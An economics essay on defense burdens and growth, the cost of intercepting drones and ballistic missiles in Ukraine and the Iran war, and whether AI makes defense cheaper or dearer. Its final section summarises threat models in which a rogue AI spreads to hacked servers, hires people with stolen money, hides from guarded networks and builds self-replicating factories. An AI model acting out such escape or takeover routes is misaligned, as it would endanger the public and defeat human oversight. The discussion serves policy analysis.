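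Governments can also pay for military spending by cutting other programs. In military booms financed mainly this way, Balima and colleagues found that social spending, including education, fell by about one percentage point of output within three years. National accounts treat most education spending as consumption, but it builds skills that raise later output, so cutting it slows growth in the same way as cutting investment. But such cuts are not typical. Marzian and Trebesch found little evidence that military booms reduced social spending.

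Defense also competes with civilian firms for skilled people. *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth* (Simpartl, 2024) describes research showing that arms production attracts highly skilled workers and raises their wages. A civilian firm that loses its engineers may develop fewer products, and this loss would not appear in figures for investment in buildings and machines.

### How insecurity discourages saving

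A country without adequate defense may also invest little, because others may take what it builds. Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim's *Predation and Accumulation* (1996) models producers who decide how much to save while a predator decides how much to take. Francisco Gonzalez (2007) studied growth in an economy where the security of property depends on how much people spend to protect and seize it. In such models, the threat of seizure lowers the reward for saving.

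For example, suppose a group's wealth earns 5% a year and the group consumes 3% of it, so its wealth grows by 2%. Raiders then begin to take an average of 1% of its wealth each year. If the group keeps consuming 3%, its growth falls to 1%. But the raids may also change how much it saves. In the standard theory of saving, wealth grows at

(return − impatience)/σ,

where impatience is the rate at which people discount future consumption and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption from year to year. If σ is 0.5, people react to the lower return by saving less, and growth falls to zero. If σ is 2, they save more to make up for the losses, and growth falls only to 1.5%.

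In this example, the raiders take a fifth of the group's yearly output, since output is 5% of wealth. Protection that ended the raids would be worth buying even if it took almost 20% of output. Comparing a defended country with one that faces no threat overstates how much defense slows growth, because the defended country might have grown even more slowly without its army.

Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver (2026), writing on the IMF's blog, report that in countries with major fighting, output falls by about 3% at first and by about 7% within five years, and that the losses are still visible after a decade. If a war lowers output by 7% for ten years, the total loss is 70% of one year's output. Spending an extra 1% of output on defense every year would then pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of war by about 1.4 percentage points. Balima and colleagues cite research that found only a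 small decline in conflict after defense spending rose, and only in the long run.

### Demand and military research

Military orders can put idle workers and machines to use. Economists measure this with a multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of government spending. If the multiplier is 1, the economy produces the additional arms without giving up anything else. If it is below 1, other spending falls by the difference.

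*Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki 2025) reviews estimates of the multiplier, the amount by which output rises for each extra dollar of military spending. One study of US data that includes both world wars found a multiplier of about two thirds, so private consumption and investment together fell by about a dollar for every three dollars of military spending. A comparison of military purchases across US states gave 1.5, and Balima and colleagues find an average close to 1. A common lower bound of 0.6 implies that private spending falls by at most 40 cents per dollar of military spending, so f is at most 0.4 in the short run, even if the entire fall is in investment.

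These estimates are of little use for judging the effect of a burden that lasts for generations. The multiplier measures the response to a change in spending, and a country that keeps its burden at 20% for a century does not get a new stimulus every year. Once its workers and factories are fully employed, producing more arms means producing less of something else. In the United States during the Second World War, total output grew dramatically, but car makers switched to military production and private consumption fell.

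Military research may bring more lasting gains. Ilzetzki estimates that a temporary rise in military spending of 1% of output could increase long-run productivity by a quarter of a percent. If the rise lasted one year and the gain never faded, the additional output would cover the cost in about four years. Ilzetzki also studied American aircraft plants in the Second World War and found that a 1% rise in demand increased productivity by 0.4% within a year. Plants already working near capacity adopted assembly-line methods from the car industry.

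Such gains raise a country's share of resources only if its rivals do not get them too. According to research on microchips that Ilzetzki cites, foreign producers learned as much from a firm's experience as other domestic producers did. Another study found that competitors acquired a firm's new knowledge within 12 to 18 months. A country that buys its weapons abroad may not gain much knowledge, and European countries import nearly 80% of their military equipment from outside the European Union. Some of the research that Simpartl reviews also suggests that armies now benefit more from civilian technology than civilian firms do from military technology.

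### Fifty years of growth studies

The statistical debate began with the economist Emile Benoit, who compared 44 developing countries between 1950 and 1965. In work published in 1973 and 1978, he reported that the countries with the heaviest defense burdens also tended to grow fastest. Later researchers disagreed on whether the relationship was positive or negative. In a 1995 review, Rati Ram called Benoit's result fragile, but also found it hard to conclude that defense spending harmed growth overall.

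*Military expenditure and economic growth* (Dunne and Tian, 2013) surveyed almost 170 studies and found stronger evidence in the more recent ones that military spending harms growth. Of the studies that relied mainly on data from after the Cold War, 53% found a negative effect, compared with 38% of those that used earlier data. These counts give weak and strong studies equal weight.

A meta-analysis combines the estimates themselves and can give more weight to the precise ones. Three of them reached three different answers.

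| Meta-analysis | Average effect of military spending on growth |
|---|---|
| Alptekin and Levine, 2012 | Slightly positive |
| Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt, 2019 | None |
| Simpartl, 2024 | Slightly negative |

*Military expenditure and economic growth* (Alptekin and Levine, 2012) combined 169 estimates from 32 studies. It found no support for a negative effect of military spending on growth, either in general or in poorer countries, but found a positive effect in developed countries. *Meta-analysis, military expenditures and growth* (Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt) extended this work to a much larger sample. Ilzetzki reports that the relationship disappeared in that sample.

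Simpartl converted 405 estimates from 67 studies into partial correlations, which measure, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities move together after accounting for other influences. The average was −0.072, compared with 0.056 in Alptekin and Levine's data. Correcting for the tendency of journals to publish striking results gave values between −0.107 and −0.052. The square of −0.072 is about 0.005, which means that differences in military spending account for about half a percent of the remaining variation in growth.

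The negative effect is stronger in studies that use data from the 1990s. Simpartl takes this as a sign that countries gained from cutting their armies after the Cold War. However, that decade also brought the collapse of central planning and several financial crises, so it is an unusual period to generalize from.

The two largest Western economies did not obviously gain from disarmament either. US military spending fell from 8% of output in the 1960s to less than 4%, while yearly growth fell from about 4% to below 3%. In the European Union, military spending fell from 5% of output to less than 1.5%, while growth fell from over 4% to about 2%. Ilzetzki concludes that other factors affect growth much more than military spending does.

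That conclusion is compatible with slow erosion. Even if all defense spending comes out of investment, the 15-point gap between A and B lowers A's growth by only 0.75 points a year relative to B's at a 5% return. National growth rates vary by several points from year to year, so a study covering a few decades could easily miss an effect that would halve a country's relative size over several centuries. The effect on investment would be a better guide. Ilzetzki cites a 2020 study by Dunne and Smith that found no relationship between military spending and either investment or growth.

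### Growth and threat both drive spending

Most of these studies are hard to interpret because military budgets respond to both the economy and danger. A fast-growing country collects more tax and can afford a larger army, so military spending appears to help growth even if it contributes nothing. A threatened country also arms more, but the threat deters investors and a war destroys factories, so military spending appears to cause damage that came from the threat or the war.

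The security burden also rises when output falls, because it is measured as a share of output. If a country spends 5% of its output on its military and output falls by a tenth, the burden rises to 5.6% without any new spending. A researcher who compares burdens with growth in the same years will therefore see a negative relationship even if military spending has no effect on growth.

Balima and colleagues tried to reduce these problems by focusing on peacetime booms. They left out countries with long histories of conflict and developing countries that depend on exports of oil or other commodities, where higher export prices can raise both output and military budgets. After a peacetime boom began, output rose to more than 3% above what it would have been without one. The increase took about two years to appear and persisted over the five years they studied. Investment and private consumption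 also rose.

For a stricter test, they looked for booms that came from foreign threats or alliance decisions and had little to do with the domestic economy. They had GPT-5, OpenAI's AI model, classify the reasons for 116 peacetime booms and checked its answers by hand. It identified 59 suitable cases, including the US buildups that began in 1949, 1965 and 1980. The multiplier in these cases was about 1, so the higher military spending did not noticeably reduce other spending.

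This is the best evidence that a buildup need not reduce investment in its first few years, but it cannot rule out a gradual loss of output. The average peacetime boom raised the burden by 2.1 points. If all of that came out of investment with a 5% return, output would be about 0.5% lower after five years, and a 3% rise from higher demand would hide the loss. Productivity also rose after booms, but the three-year gain was no longer statistically significant once Balima and colleagues accounted for firms using their existing machines more intensively. They did find higher productivity over longer periods.

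The largest gains, more than 5% of output over five years, came after booms that led to a permanent increase in military spending. But Balima and colleagues classified a boom as permanent if spending had not returned to its old level ten years later. Countries whose economies did well could more easily keep paying, so the gains may partly explain why spending stayed high.

### Great powers and their rivals

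In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers five centuries of rivalry, the historian Paul Kennedy argued that military commitments can weaken even the richest states. In Kennedy's account, a country whose economy outgrows others acquires territories, allies and interests to defend, and these commitments remain when other countries start to catch up. The leader responds by spending more on its military, which diverts money from investment and speeds up its relative decline. Kennedy called this imperial overstretch. Habsburg Spain, an early example, fought on several fronts and repeatedly defaulted on its debts.

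The last step of the argument is an instance of the burden gap, and it requires f to be well above zero. The first step does not depend on military spending. A leading power can lose rank because poorer countries adopt its technology and catch up, and its heavy military budget may partly result from that decline. Evidence that declining powers spent a lot on their armies therefore does not show how much the spending contributed to their decline.

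The Soviet Union seems to fit Kennedy's thesis best. Western estimates of its military burden in the 1980s mostly ranged from 10% to 20% of output, compared with about 6% in the United States, and its growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1950s to around 2% in the early 1980s. But a burden nine points above the American one, taken entirely from investment with a 5% return, would slow growth by less than half a point a year. The Soviet Union also invested about 30% of its output, more than the United States did, so much of its military spending probably came out of consumption.

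The larger problem was that Soviet investment produced so little growth. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. It found only tentative evidence that defense spending contributed. The armed forces had first claim on engineers and good materials, which may have done more harm than the size of the defense budget suggests, but central planning also wasted resources in civilian industries.

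Postwar Japan gives the thesis only weak support, because low defense spending can explain just a small part of its fast growth. In the 1960s Japan spent about 1% of its output on defense and grew by about 10% a year, while the United States spent 8% and grew by about 4%. Even if Japan had invested the entire seven-point difference at a return of 10%, this would have added only 0.7 points to its yearly growth, about an eighth of its lead over the United States. Most of the rest came from rebuilding, high saving and adopting foreign technology. Japan's growth slowed sharply after 1990, although its military burden was still about 1%.

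West Germany is weaker evidence for the thesis. It spent about 4% of output on defense in the 1960s, which was not an especially light burden, and still grew at least as fast as the United States. West Germany and Japan also both relied on American protection, so they resemble the bystander in the earlier example of three groups. They gained share relative to the United States partly because it paid for some of their safety.

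South Korea faced a hostile neighbor and spent about 5% of its output on defense through much of the 1970s and 1980s, while its economy grew by 8% or 9% a year. Israel's economy grew by around 10% a year between the wars of 1967 and 1973, although defense took a fifth of output or more. After the 1973 war, defense spending peaked at about 30% of output, and growth fell to roughly 3% a year for a decade. The oil crisis and high inflation also hurt Israel in those years, so the slowdown is not clear evidence that heavy military spending reduces growth.

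South Korea and Israel both received large amounts of American aid, which paid for part of their defense. The threats they faced also gave them strong reasons to educate their workers and build advanced industries, and countries that failed to do so under similar threats may not have survived to appear in the data. Their records show that a country can grow very fast for a decade or two while carrying a heavy military burden, but not how fast these two would have grown if they had been safe.

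### When other spending displaces defense

Competition with civilian spending can also shrink the military. Brookings' *In a dangerous world, defense spending will be squeezed* (November 2026) warned that the US budget has little room for more defense spending. According to Brookings figures reported by Pringle (2026) in *US defense spend falls to 13% of federal budget*, defense fell from 49% of federal spending in 1962 to 13% today. It amounted to 2.8% of output in 2026, and Brookings expects it to stay near 3% through 2030, the lowest level since the Second World War. SIPRI, which defines military spending broadly, put it at 3.1% of output in 2025.

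| US federal spending, fiscal year 2026 | Total | Increase over 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid | Almost $3.5 trillion | $217 billion |
| Net interest on the debt | $1.14 trillion | $114 billion |
| Defense | $917 billion | $48 billion |

Social Security pays pensions, and Medicare and Medicaid pay for health care, mainly for people who are old or poor. Interest payments now exceed the defense budget and grew more than twice as much in dollars over the year. The government ran a deficit of $1.9 trillion, so interest is likely to keep rising. Some of that interest comes from past wars and buildups, because governments borrow to pay for most of a typical defense boom and do not always repay the debt.

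These figures help explain why the gains from disarmament have been hard to find. The US defense burden has fallen by about six points of output since 1962. If all that money had gone into investment with a 5% return, growth would now be about 0.3 points a year higher. But pensions and medical care are mostly consumption. When benefit programs absorb the money cut from defense, f is close to zero, and the country consumes more without growing faster.

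The same pressure may leave a rich country with inadequate defense. Pringle also cites a warning that two decades of Chinese military investment have largely negated the US advantage in the western Pacific. Raising the US burden by one percentage point would cost about $330 billion a year, roughly as much as interest payments would grow in three years at their 2026 pace. The US economy could support the increase, since it grew quickly in 1962 under a burden about three times as heavy as today's. Persuading voters to accept higher taxes or lower benefits would be harder.

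## Whether cheap drones force a large defense bill

Long-range attack drones are cheap enough to launch by the thousand. The Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds in several versions, costs $20,000 to $50,000 by most estimates. A Patriot missile, the main Western defense against faster weapons, costs about $4 million. A defender that fired Patriots at every Shahed would run out of money long before the attacker did, so defenders in Ukraine and the Middle East have looked for cheaper ways to shoot drones down.

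### From the price of a missile to a share of output

The cost-exchange ratio is the price of stopping one weapon divided by the price of that weapon. If a defender fires two Patriots at a $35,000 drone, the ratio is about 229. Dar (2026), in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics*, argues that a high ratio wears defenders down even when every attack fails, because it drains their budgets and their stocks of missiles. But the ratio is the same whether the attacker launches ten drones a year or 50,000, and it ignores the size of the defender's economy. The burden depends on the whole bill:

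burden = (attacks per year × interceptors per attack × price of an interceptor) / yearly output.

For a country that produces $200 billion a year, roughly Ukraine's output, firing two Patriot missiles at each of ten drones costs 0.04% of annual output. Doing the same against 50,000 drones costs $400 billion, or 200% of output, which no country could pay. Firing two $5,000 interceptors at each of those 50,000 drones instead costs $500 million, or 0.25% of output.

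Such interceptors now exist. *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, 2026) gives a price of $5,000 for Guardian, a small drone that the American firm Powerus builds with Ukrainian technology to crash into incoming drones. Coyote, a more sophisticated interceptor from Raytheon, costs about $126,500. Russia's attacks are also now larger than in the example. The Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026) reports an average of 273 long-range drones a day in the week of November 22–28, or about 100,000 a year. The table applies the formula to that rate, with two interceptors for each drone.

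| Interceptor | Price | Yearly bill | Share of a $200 billion output | Cost-exchange ratio against a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | $5,000 | $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.29 |
| Coyote | $126,500 | $25 billion | 13% | 7.2 |
| Patriot | $4 million | $800 billion | 400% | 229 |

Dar claims that prolonged defense spending above 10% of output typically destabilizes an economy, though Israel spent about 20% for years while its economy grew quickly.

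Defenders use a mix of weapons, and the expensive ones dominate the average price. If 99 of every 100 drones meet $5,000 interceptors and the last one takes Patriots, the average price per interceptor rises to about $45,000, and the yearly bill rises from $1 billion to $9 billion, or 4.5% of output. The bill also depends on accuracy. A defender that fires one interceptor at a time until one hits needs two per drone on average if half of them hit, and four if a quarter do. The formula leaves out radars, launchers and crews, which a country has to pay for even in a year without attacks.

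### Ukraine's cheap interceptors and Russia's faster drones

Ukraine tested interceptor drones in combat in 2025 and began using them on a large scale in the spring of 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors flew nearly 55% more missions in March than in February, and that by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in a single week that month, but its attacks then declined noticeably.

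Russia responded within a few months with jet-powered drones, which fly much faster than propeller-driven Shaheds and are harder to intercept. It launched about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and 2,730 in September. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, reports that Ukraine stopped about 55% of those launched in September. By early December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80% or more, and at 95% to 100% for ordinary Shaheds.

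This improvement did little more than keep pace with heavier attacks. In September, about 290 jet drones a week got through. By the last full week of November, Russia was launching nearly twice as many jet drones as in September. Ukraine shot down 77% of them that week, but 255 still got through, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026).

The jet drones also raised the price of each interception. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of them, and that Ukraine has trouble getting enough missiles for the F-16s. At the late-November rate, F-16s would have to shoot down about 18,000 jet drones a year. If each interception used one $500,000 missile, roughly the price of an American Sidewinder, the bill would be $9 billion a year, or 4.5% of output. Using guided rockets at $30,000 each would cut the bill to 0.3% of output.

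Faster interceptor drones could also reduce the bill. Even at $20,000 each, sending two against every jet drone would cost about 1.2% of output. According to Harasym and colleagues, Ukraine has developed such interceptors but still has to refine and mass-produce them.

Guns and jamming can cost even less per drone. In its account of October's fighting, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) lists mobile gun crews and electronic warfare alongside aircraft, missiles and interceptor drones. Ukraine stopped about 7,100 Shaheds, jet Shaheds and decoys that month, and more than 43,000 of the small drones that both armies use near the front. Sending a $5,000 interceptor at each of those small drones would cost $2.6 billion a year, or 1.3% of output. Once installed, a jammer can divert many drones for little more than the cost of electricity.

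Autonomous guidance lets an attacker use fewer drones and weakens jamming, one of the defender's cheapest weapons. Jamming works against a drone that relies on satellite navigation or a radio link to its pilot, but much less well against one that recognizes its target with a camera and an onboard computer. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones could then do the work of eight or nine.

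Defenders benefit when an interceptor can steer itself through the last seconds of a chase. If this raised its hit rate from 50% to 80%, the average number of interceptors needed per drone would fall from 2 to 1.25, cutting the bill by more than a third. Autonomy can also let one operator supervise several interceptors, which helps a country short of soldiers.

### Missiles that cheap interceptors cannot stop

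Interceptor drones cannot stop ballistic missiles, which come down at several times the speed of sound. Army Times (2026) quotes a CSIS assessment that there are "no good alternatives" to the American Patriot and THAAD systems for stopping them. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down just 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and late November.

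Those figures imply that Russia launched about 325 such missiles in under three months, a rate of about 1,400 a year. Firing two Patriots at each would cost about $11 billion a year, or 5.6% of Ukraine's output. Stopping 1,400 missiles would cost about eleven times as much as stopping 100,000 drones with $5,000 interceptors.

Money alone could not buy that protection, because it would take 2,800 Patriot interceptors a year. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that the United States received 172 in the 2026 fiscal year and used more than 1,000 in its war with Iran.

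That war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones. US forces intercepted more than 1,700 of them in about six weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says*. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes the defense as largely successful, although some attacks got through, causing casualties and extensive damage to bases. By late August the United States had used about 1,500 Patriot missiles, or 65% of its stock, according to AP's *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the US stock of THAAD interceptors fell from 452 before the war to between 234 and 278 by the end of July.

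The United States could easily afford these losses. At $4 million each, 1,500 Patriots cost $6 billion, or 0.02% of the country's yearly output. Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026) quotes a Congressional Budget Office estimate of about $38 billion, or 0.1% of output, for the whole war up to August 1.

The shortage of interceptors mattered more than their cost. Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that President Trump shelved plans to escalate the war partly because stocks were low. In May, before the fighting resumed in July, CSIS expected the United States to need until 2029 to rebuild those stocks even without further fighting.

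More interceptors are on the way, but the cheap ones will arrive first. Stephen N R reports that factories affiliated with Powerus make about 3,000 interceptor drones a month, and that the firm aims for 15,000 a month by mid-2027. At that rate, it would make 180,000 a year for $900 million, nearly enough to send two at every long-range drone Russia launches. Lockheed Martin, which makes the Patriot missile, plans a version that costs about half as much but doesn't expect to test it until 2028.

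### Two tests of whether a defense is worth buying

A defender under attack can compare the price of an interception with the damage it prevents. If a drone would do $1 million of damage on average and two interceptors stop it 90% of the time, the pair is worth up to $900,000. Two Guardian or Coyote interceptors cost well below that, but two Patriots are justified only if the drone is heading for something worth at least about $9 million, such as a power station or a crowded building.

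The price of the drone doesn't affect this test. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, Schelling (1967) recalls being asked whether he would buy a $100 nylon vest to protect himself from a five-cent bullet. He thought that anyone who valued his life obviously would, even at a ratio of 2,000 to 1. The ratio matters to the person buying the bullet, who wastes money if vests are cheap and does well if they are expensive.

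Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, proposed a stricter test in a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985 (State Department, *Editorial Note*), when the United States was considering a defense against Soviet nuclear missiles. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), he said that missile defenses had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition means that additional offensive arms must cost more than the additional defense needed to defeat them, so that the attacker has a strong reason not to build more (State Department, *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, 1985).

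This amounts to a cost-exchange ratio below 1 for the next weapon the attacker adds. Against a $35,000 Shahed, two Guardians meet the criterion with a ratio of 0.29, while two Coyotes fail it with a ratio of 7.2. The Coyotes are still well worth firing if the drone would do $1 million of damage, but a defender that relies on them should expect the attacker to send more drones. Decoys make the criterion harder to meet. If an attacker sends a $5,000 decoy that looks like a Shahed on radar, the two Guardians that stop it cost twice as much as the decoy.

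The ratio of defense cost to attack cost can change quickly. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, which supported Reagan's program, argued that costs change as technology and military doctrine change. A Soviet source it cites claimed that countermeasures would cost only 1% to 2% as much as the defense. Ukraine's experience supports Heritage's argument, though the ratio there has moved in both directions. Interceptor drones brought it below 1 for ordinary Shaheds within about a year, but Russia's jet drones then forced Ukraine back to more expensive weapons for part of the attack.

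### When an enemy's expense is worth paying for

An attacker may launch drones it expects to lose, simply to make the defender spend. Schelling argued that an enemy's costs count in your favor when they take resources from another part of the same conflict. Patriots the United States fired at Iranian missiles were no longer available for Europe or Asia. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reports that Ukraine was urgently seeking more Patriots in August. Since the United States could not replace the missiles for years, each was worth more than its $4 million price.

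If the enemy pays for its defense by cutting civilian consumption, its forces lose nothing, and the attacker gains neither a military advantage nor a larger share of resources.

To force heavy defense spending, a threat must also be one the enemy can afford to defend against. Schelling cites the Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War, which at its height led Germany to devote up to a third of its military production to air defense. If a defense costs too much for what it achieves, the enemy will not buy it, and the attack will not divert any resources to defense. Russia's ballistic missiles come close to this case. Ukraine can stop so few of them that they cause a lot of destruction but little spending on interceptors. Low spending on air defense may therefore mean either that defense is cheap or that the country is going without it.

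Comparing the two sides' costs requires what Schelling calls an exchange rate. He saw no reason why this rate should generally equate the two sides' dollars or their percentages of output. But percentages of output are the right measure for shares of resources.

Russia's economy is about ten times the size of Ukraine's. At the prices in the table, 100,000 Shaheds a year would cost Russia 0.17% of its output, and stopping them with Guardians would cost Ukraine 0.5%. Ukraine would spend less money than Russia but three times the share of its output, so a defense can meet Nitze's criterion and still lower the defender's share of resources. Fenbert also cites a statement by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons next year. That is about 0.6% of Russia's output, but matching it dollar for dollar would take 6% of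 Ukraine's.

Iran is in the opposite position, because the US economy is roughly 80 times as large as its own. If both countries fund this spending by cutting investment, Iran gains on the United States only when each dollar it spends makes the United States spend more than $80. Shooting down Shahed drones with Patriot missiles costs the United States more than $80 per Iranian dollar, while using Coyote interceptors costs far less than that.

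### How long the expense lasts

The daily cost of the Iran war fell quickly. Park's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* puts the total at $11.3 billion after six days and $16.5 billion after twelve, so the second six days cost less than half as much as the first. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* had predicted that costs would fall as US forces switched to cheaper munitions and Iran launched fewer drones and missiles. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a month of fighting at July's intensity would cost $3 billion. Annualized, spending fell from about 2% of US output to 0.1%. Both figures include the bombing of Iran as well as air defense.

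Peace reduces the bill for expensive missiles further, because a country can store them for years. If Ukraine had 2,800 Patriots and replaced them every 20 years, it would spend $560 million a year, or about 0.3% of its output. Firing the same number every year would cost 5.6% of its output.

Cheap interceptors may become obsolete sooner. Within months of their first large-scale use, Ukraine's interceptor drones faced jet-powered targets that most of them could not catch. A country that had to replace 200,000 obsolete Guardians every year would spend $1 billion a year, even in peacetime. The need to keep redesigning cheap defenses is the strongest evidence from these wars that defense will be a permanent burden.

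That burden would be small, at 0.5% of output for Ukraine. If a rival had no such expense, Ukraine's relative size would take about 2,800 years to halve at a 5% return, or 460 years at a 30% return. Ukraine's military burden of about 40% comes mostly from the rest of the war, including the soldiers, artillery and vehicles it needs to hold a long front against a larger neighbor.

The bill would be much larger if ballistic missiles became nearly as plentiful as drones. Stopping 10,000 ballistic missiles a year with two Patriot interceptors each would cost $80 billion, or 40% of Ukraine's output. That expense would last until someone found a cheap way to stop them, as Ukraine did for ordinary Shahed drones.

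## Whether AI makes adequate defense cheaper or dearer

Ukraine needed factories to spread its cheap defense against Shahed drones, but software costs almost nothing to copy. A new defense against hackers can therefore reach computers around the world within days, and so can a new attack. AI models can now find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them, and write repairs. If AI changes the cost of defense, the change should appear early in computer security, which is also the field with the best measurements.

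### The case that defense gets cheaper

Defensive acceleration is the main program for making defense cheaper. Its best-known advocate, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants protective technology to outpace weapons without giving central authorities more power (*d/acc*, 2025). He thinks free and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy, and expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest, when it is hard.

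The objection Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be enough time. If AI matches humans within three years and far surpasses them three years later, better defenses could arrive too late. He therefore also considers ways to slow dangerous AI, including an emergency cut of 90% to 99% in the world's available computing power for a year or two. He also suggests holding computer owners liable if an AI hacks their machines and uses them to cause a catastrophe. That would raise security spending at first, but it would also make owners pay for risks they now impose on others.

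In software, defenders have an advantage because they can test a program before attackers see it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe how Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program. The fix was ready before the flawed version was released. A program also contains a finite number of flaws, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software eventually favors the defender as both sides search harder for them.

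Formal verification could remove whole classes of software flaws. It means writing a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, then having a computer check the proof. A proof that a program never writes outside its assigned memory, for example, rules out one of the most common ways to take over a computer. Such proofs used to be extremely expensive. For example, seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*).

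At $200,000 per person-year, that is about $460 per line of code. Kleppmann notes that for most software, bugs were expected to cost less than proving their absence, but he predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream. If AI cut the cost a hundredfold, proving a million-line program correct would cost about $4.6 million instead of $460 million. For a program with a million users, that is $4.60 each, which they would pay only once unless the program changes.

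Verification can make some attacks impossible, but it protects only the parts of a system that the proof covers. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a test that fed large numbers of unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib, a program that compresses files. The test exposed a memory error in the supporting software, which the proof did not cover. Attackers can also look for mistakes in the specification or trick an employee into giving up a password.

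### The case that defense gets dearer

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that in many scenarios, well-behaved AGIs would fail to protect the world from bad ones. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Byrnes's reasons are that attack may be easier than defense, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust their own AGIs enough to let them act. It may also be necessary to stop a bad AGI before anyone builds it.

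Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or more resilient societies would solve these problems. He sees three drastic alternatives: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, letting a friendly AGI act without human correction, or building a massive defense after a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these. If he is right, people may be unable to buy adequate defense at any price unless they accept an authority or an AI that they cannot easily control.

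*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that a defensive AI would have to obey the law, because its owners would be liable for what it did, while an attacking AI could spread to any server it could break into and hire people with stolen money. The defender would have advantages too, such as lawful access to money and staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. The essay rates computer security as moderately favorable to attackers today, but calls its ratings speculative.

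The same essay argues that if attackers can take over by winning in a single field, strength in every other field is useless. If there are ten such fields and each defense independently has a 95% chance of holding, all ten hold only 60% of the time. Three independent layers of protection in each field, each stopping 80% of attacks, would together stop 99.2%, and all ten fields would then hold 92% of the time. But layers often fail together, for instance when one stolen password opens all of them. The argument also depends on one field being enough to take over. A hacker who takes over a factory's computers does not control the factory if its workers can switch them off.

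Better computer security might also miss the main threat. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes an AI that hides from guarded networks, builds self-replicating factories, and uses them to improve itself and develop new weapons. Defenders would then have to watch the physical world as well as their networks.

*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives a reason to expect costs to rise less. When the price of oil doubles from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker that can use vegetable oil for $150 pays only half of the increase. Similarly, an organization that can no longer afford to protect a machine online can disconnect it. If being online raises a firm's output by 10%, the firm will never pay more than the value of that extra output for online security. But a firm that goes offline still produces less, even though it spends little on security.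 If its rivals can safely stay online, it falls behind them much as it would if it had to spend more on security.

### Several balances at once

The offense-defense balance depends on who is attacking, whom they are attacking and what they want, although both cases treat it as a single quantity that AI could shift one way or the other. A criminal gang looking for ransom can choose the weakest of a thousand hospitals, while a spy agency may need the records of one particular hospital. Better security at that hospital makes the spy agency's job harder, but the gang can attack a different hospital instead.

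When either of two rivals could strike first, there are two balances between attack and defense, one for each possible attacker. Suppose that for each dollar B spends on defense, A needs $2 to attack successfully, and that for each dollar B spends on attack, A needs $8 to defend itself. A is at a disadvantage in both, but defending is so much more expensive that A may prefer to strike first. That temptation would go away only if A's cost of defense fell below $2, so halving it to $4 would not be enough.

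Stronger defenses can encourage attacks. A country that has made its networks impregnable can attack other countries' networks without fearing retaliation in kind. Missile defenses raised the same worry during the Cold War. The case for defensive acceleration is stronger when it produces defenses that anyone can use. A repair to a widely used program protects every user who installs it, whoever the attacker is.

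### What it costs to protect more capable AI

AI systems also need protection. An AI that handles a firm's invoices is more useful if it can read all the accounts and make payments, but then a hacker who takes control of it can do the same. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on protecting it.

Let a be the amount of AI deployed, c its capability and d the spending on defense. A breach costs the firm λac, where λ is higher if the firm does little to contain the damage. The chance of a breach is a/(a + d), which has the same form as the simplest contest success function. The firm wants to minimize its expected loss plus its spending:

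a/(a + d) × λac + d.

One more unit of defense reduces the expected loss by λca²/(a + d)². The firm stops when that saving equals the unit's cost of 1, which gives

d/a = √(λc) − 1.

If λc is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on protecting its AI. If λc is 4, it spends one unit on defense for each unit of AI, and if λc is 9, it spends two. As λc rises from 4 to 9, the chance of a breach falls from a half to a third, but a breach does more damage, so the expected loss for each unit of AI rises from 2 to 3.

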